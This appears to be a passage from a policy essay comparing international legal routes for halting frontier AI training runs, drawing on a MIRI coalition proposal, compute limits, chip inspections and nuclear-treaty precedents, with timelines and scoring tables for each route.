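Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote their proposal because they believe AI much more capable than humans could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. They keep this body small so that it can change the rules quickly. A technical body would coordinate the limits and inspections.

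The coalition's limits would be much stricter than those in the invented example. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and would have to approve and monitor any run between 10^22 and 10^24. Existing models such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, already exceed the higher limit. The ban could last for decades. Members would also restrict research into better algorithms, to prevent developers from making more capable models with less computation.

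The inspections would be equally strict. Governments would locate existing AI chips with the help of their intelligence agencies, track new ones from the factory, and give inspectors continuous physical access to data centres. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many universities and small companies that could never train a frontier model.

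Miotti's 2023 draft sets the same upper limit but gives less weight to the two leading powers, and would be open to every state. Scher and colleagues would start with the two governments whose consent matters most and let others join later. They would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and put pressure on non-members with sanctions, visa bans and export controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the 2026 proposal described earlier, would have a broader multilateral body deal with serious violations.

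The coalition would start with considerable practical power, because the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control much of the equipment and many of the components that chipmakers need. Taiwan could take part more easily than in a UN scheme, because international bodies have found ways to include it. For example, it belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", alongside China.

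A treaty among a few states can also take effect quickly. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took ten days to agree on a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It needed only their three ratifications and entered into force 77 days after they agreed on it. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications and entered into force more than four years after it opened for signature. But a coalition's treaty does not bind states outside it. France and China refused to join the 1963 treaty, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

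A coalition would have fewer legal options than the Council against a country that stayed outside the treaty. Its members could stop selling chips to that country, although it might challenge them at the World Trade Organization, as China did in December 2022 over American chip controls. Scher and colleagues also want members to disrupt dangerous projects if necessary. The Charter forbids attacking a data centre in another country unless the Council has authorised it or the attacker is acting in self-defence against an armed attack, and training a model is not an armed attack. A coalition that wanted to use force lawfully would therefore probably have to go to the Council.

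Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They sensibly propose building up to it in stages, but governments might accept the early stages and stop there.

### The invented example on four timelines

Suppose again that the technical body reports on Monday 1 March 2027 that a model can carry out AI research without human help. The table shows when a halt might begin if each route moved at the pace of a fast or a slow precedent.

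| Route | Fast precedent | Slow precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency decision | Order on 6 March (North Korea, 2006) | Order on 22 May (North Korea, late 2016) |
| Referral treaty, already in force | Treaty duty on 1 March; Council order against a violator on 11 May (North Korea, 1993) | Treaty duty on 1 March; Council order against a violator on 25 September (Iran, 2006) |
| US–China agreement | Agreement on 25 March, Council order on 7 April (Syria, 2013) | Council order in late October 2028 (Iran, 2013 to 2015) |
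| Coalition treaty | In force on 27 May (nuclear test ban, 1963) | In force in mid-June 2031 (Chemical Weapons Convention) |

The emergency decision looks like the fastest route, but its dates hold only if no one vetoes it. Under current American policy, the United States would veto it, so there would be no order. A company that began a 29-day training run on 1 March would have to stop after five days on the fast timeline, but on the slow one it would have finished the new model seven weeks before the order.

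The timeline for the referral treaty assumes that members have already promised to stop large training runs for six months as soon as the technical body makes a finding, without waiting for a Council vote. It also assumes that one member lets a company continue and that the treaty's board refers the case to the Council on 1 April. In 1993 the Council took 40 days to respond after the IAEA's board found that North Korea had broken its inspection agreement, and it only called upon North Korea to comply. In 2006 it took 177 days to order Iran to suspend enrichment. If the Council took as long as it did with Iran, it would act more than three weeks after the halt had expired on 1 September. If the treaty did not yet exist on 1 March, this route would take years.

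The fast timeline for the US–China agreement is based on 2013, when the United States and Russia reached their plan 24 days after the sarin attack at Ghouta. Syria was a small country that both could put pressure on, and neither had to give anything up. A halt would restrict American and Chinese companies, so the talks might take far longer. The two governments could reduce the danger by telling their companies to stop training while they negotiated, but each would want a way to check that the other had done so.

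The coalition treaty's fast timeline is the least realistic. The ten days of test-ban talks in 1963 followed five years of negotiations that had settled much of the detail. Verification had been the hardest question, and the negotiators avoided it by leaving out underground tests, which were difficult to detect from abroad. An AI coalition could not leave out the activity that is hardest to observe, training in an ordinary-looking data centre, because that is what it wants to stop.

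### Scoring the routes

These scores are rough judgments on a scale from 1 (poor) to 5 (good). They apply to governments starting from where they were in November 2026, with no AI treaty, no inspectorate and no US–China agreement on training.

| Route | Reach | Speed | Freedom from a veto | Verification | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency decision | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Referral treaty | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
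| US–China agreement plus Council order | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Coalition treaty | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Both routes that end in a binding Council order get the top score for reach because they cover every UN member. The treaties score lower because they cover only the countries that join, but they would score lower still if a handful of governments didn't control most of the chip supply. For a six-month halt, the scores overstate the difference, since few countries have the computers for a frontier run.

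The speed scores follow from the timelines. The referral treaty scores lowest because governments would have to negotiate it, ratify it and set up its inspectorate before anyone could refer a violation. If it already existed, it would be the fastest of the four and score 5.

A veto could block an emergency decision. It matters less to a referral treaty, because members would need a Council vote only for enforcement, not to be bound by their duties. The US–China agreement removes the two most dangerous vetoes but leaves three others, and Russia would probably want something in return for its vote. A coalition treaty needs no Council vote unless its members decide to use force. The US and China would still have to consent to it, though, so either could in practice block it by refusing to sign.

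Verification would be weakest under an emergency decision because it would begin before any inspectors were ready. The United States and China already watch each other closely with satellites and spies, and an agreement between them could add inspections or chip records. A coalition could demand more, as the plan by Scher and colleagues shows, but it would have no right to enter countries that stayed out. The referral treaty scores highest because its inspectors would know the large data centres before a crisis began. The IAEA's record in Iran suggests that such knowledge takes years to build and that a government can cut off access within days.

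The referral treaty has an advantage in legitimacy because every state it binds has agreed to its rules and has a say in its governing body. An emergency decision has the authority of the Charter, but most states would have no vote on it. The same is true of the US–China route, where two powers would also write the terms. A coalition treaty has its members' consent, but it would put pressure on outsiders who had accepted neither its rules nor its institutions, and would do so without the Council's approval. Supporters could reply that the danger justifies this pressure, and outsiders would be more likely to believe them if the coalition first published its evidence and accepted inspections of its own laboratories.

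Adding up each row would be a mistake, because one low score can make a route fail. An emergency decision that the United States vetoes binds no states, however many it would have bound if adopted. Of the two routes that could bind every UN member, the one that begins with a US–China agreement is more likely to succeed, because the two governments whose consent is hardest to get would have agreed before the vote. But neither government is currently seeking such an agreement.

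The routes can also follow one another. The United States and China could stop their own companies on the day they agreed, the Council could extend the halt to other countries, and governments could use the six months to negotiate a treaty with inspectors. The history of nuclear testing suggests that six months would be too short. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958, without a treaty, while they negotiated a permanent ban. They had not agreed on inspections when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the partial ban came almost two years later.
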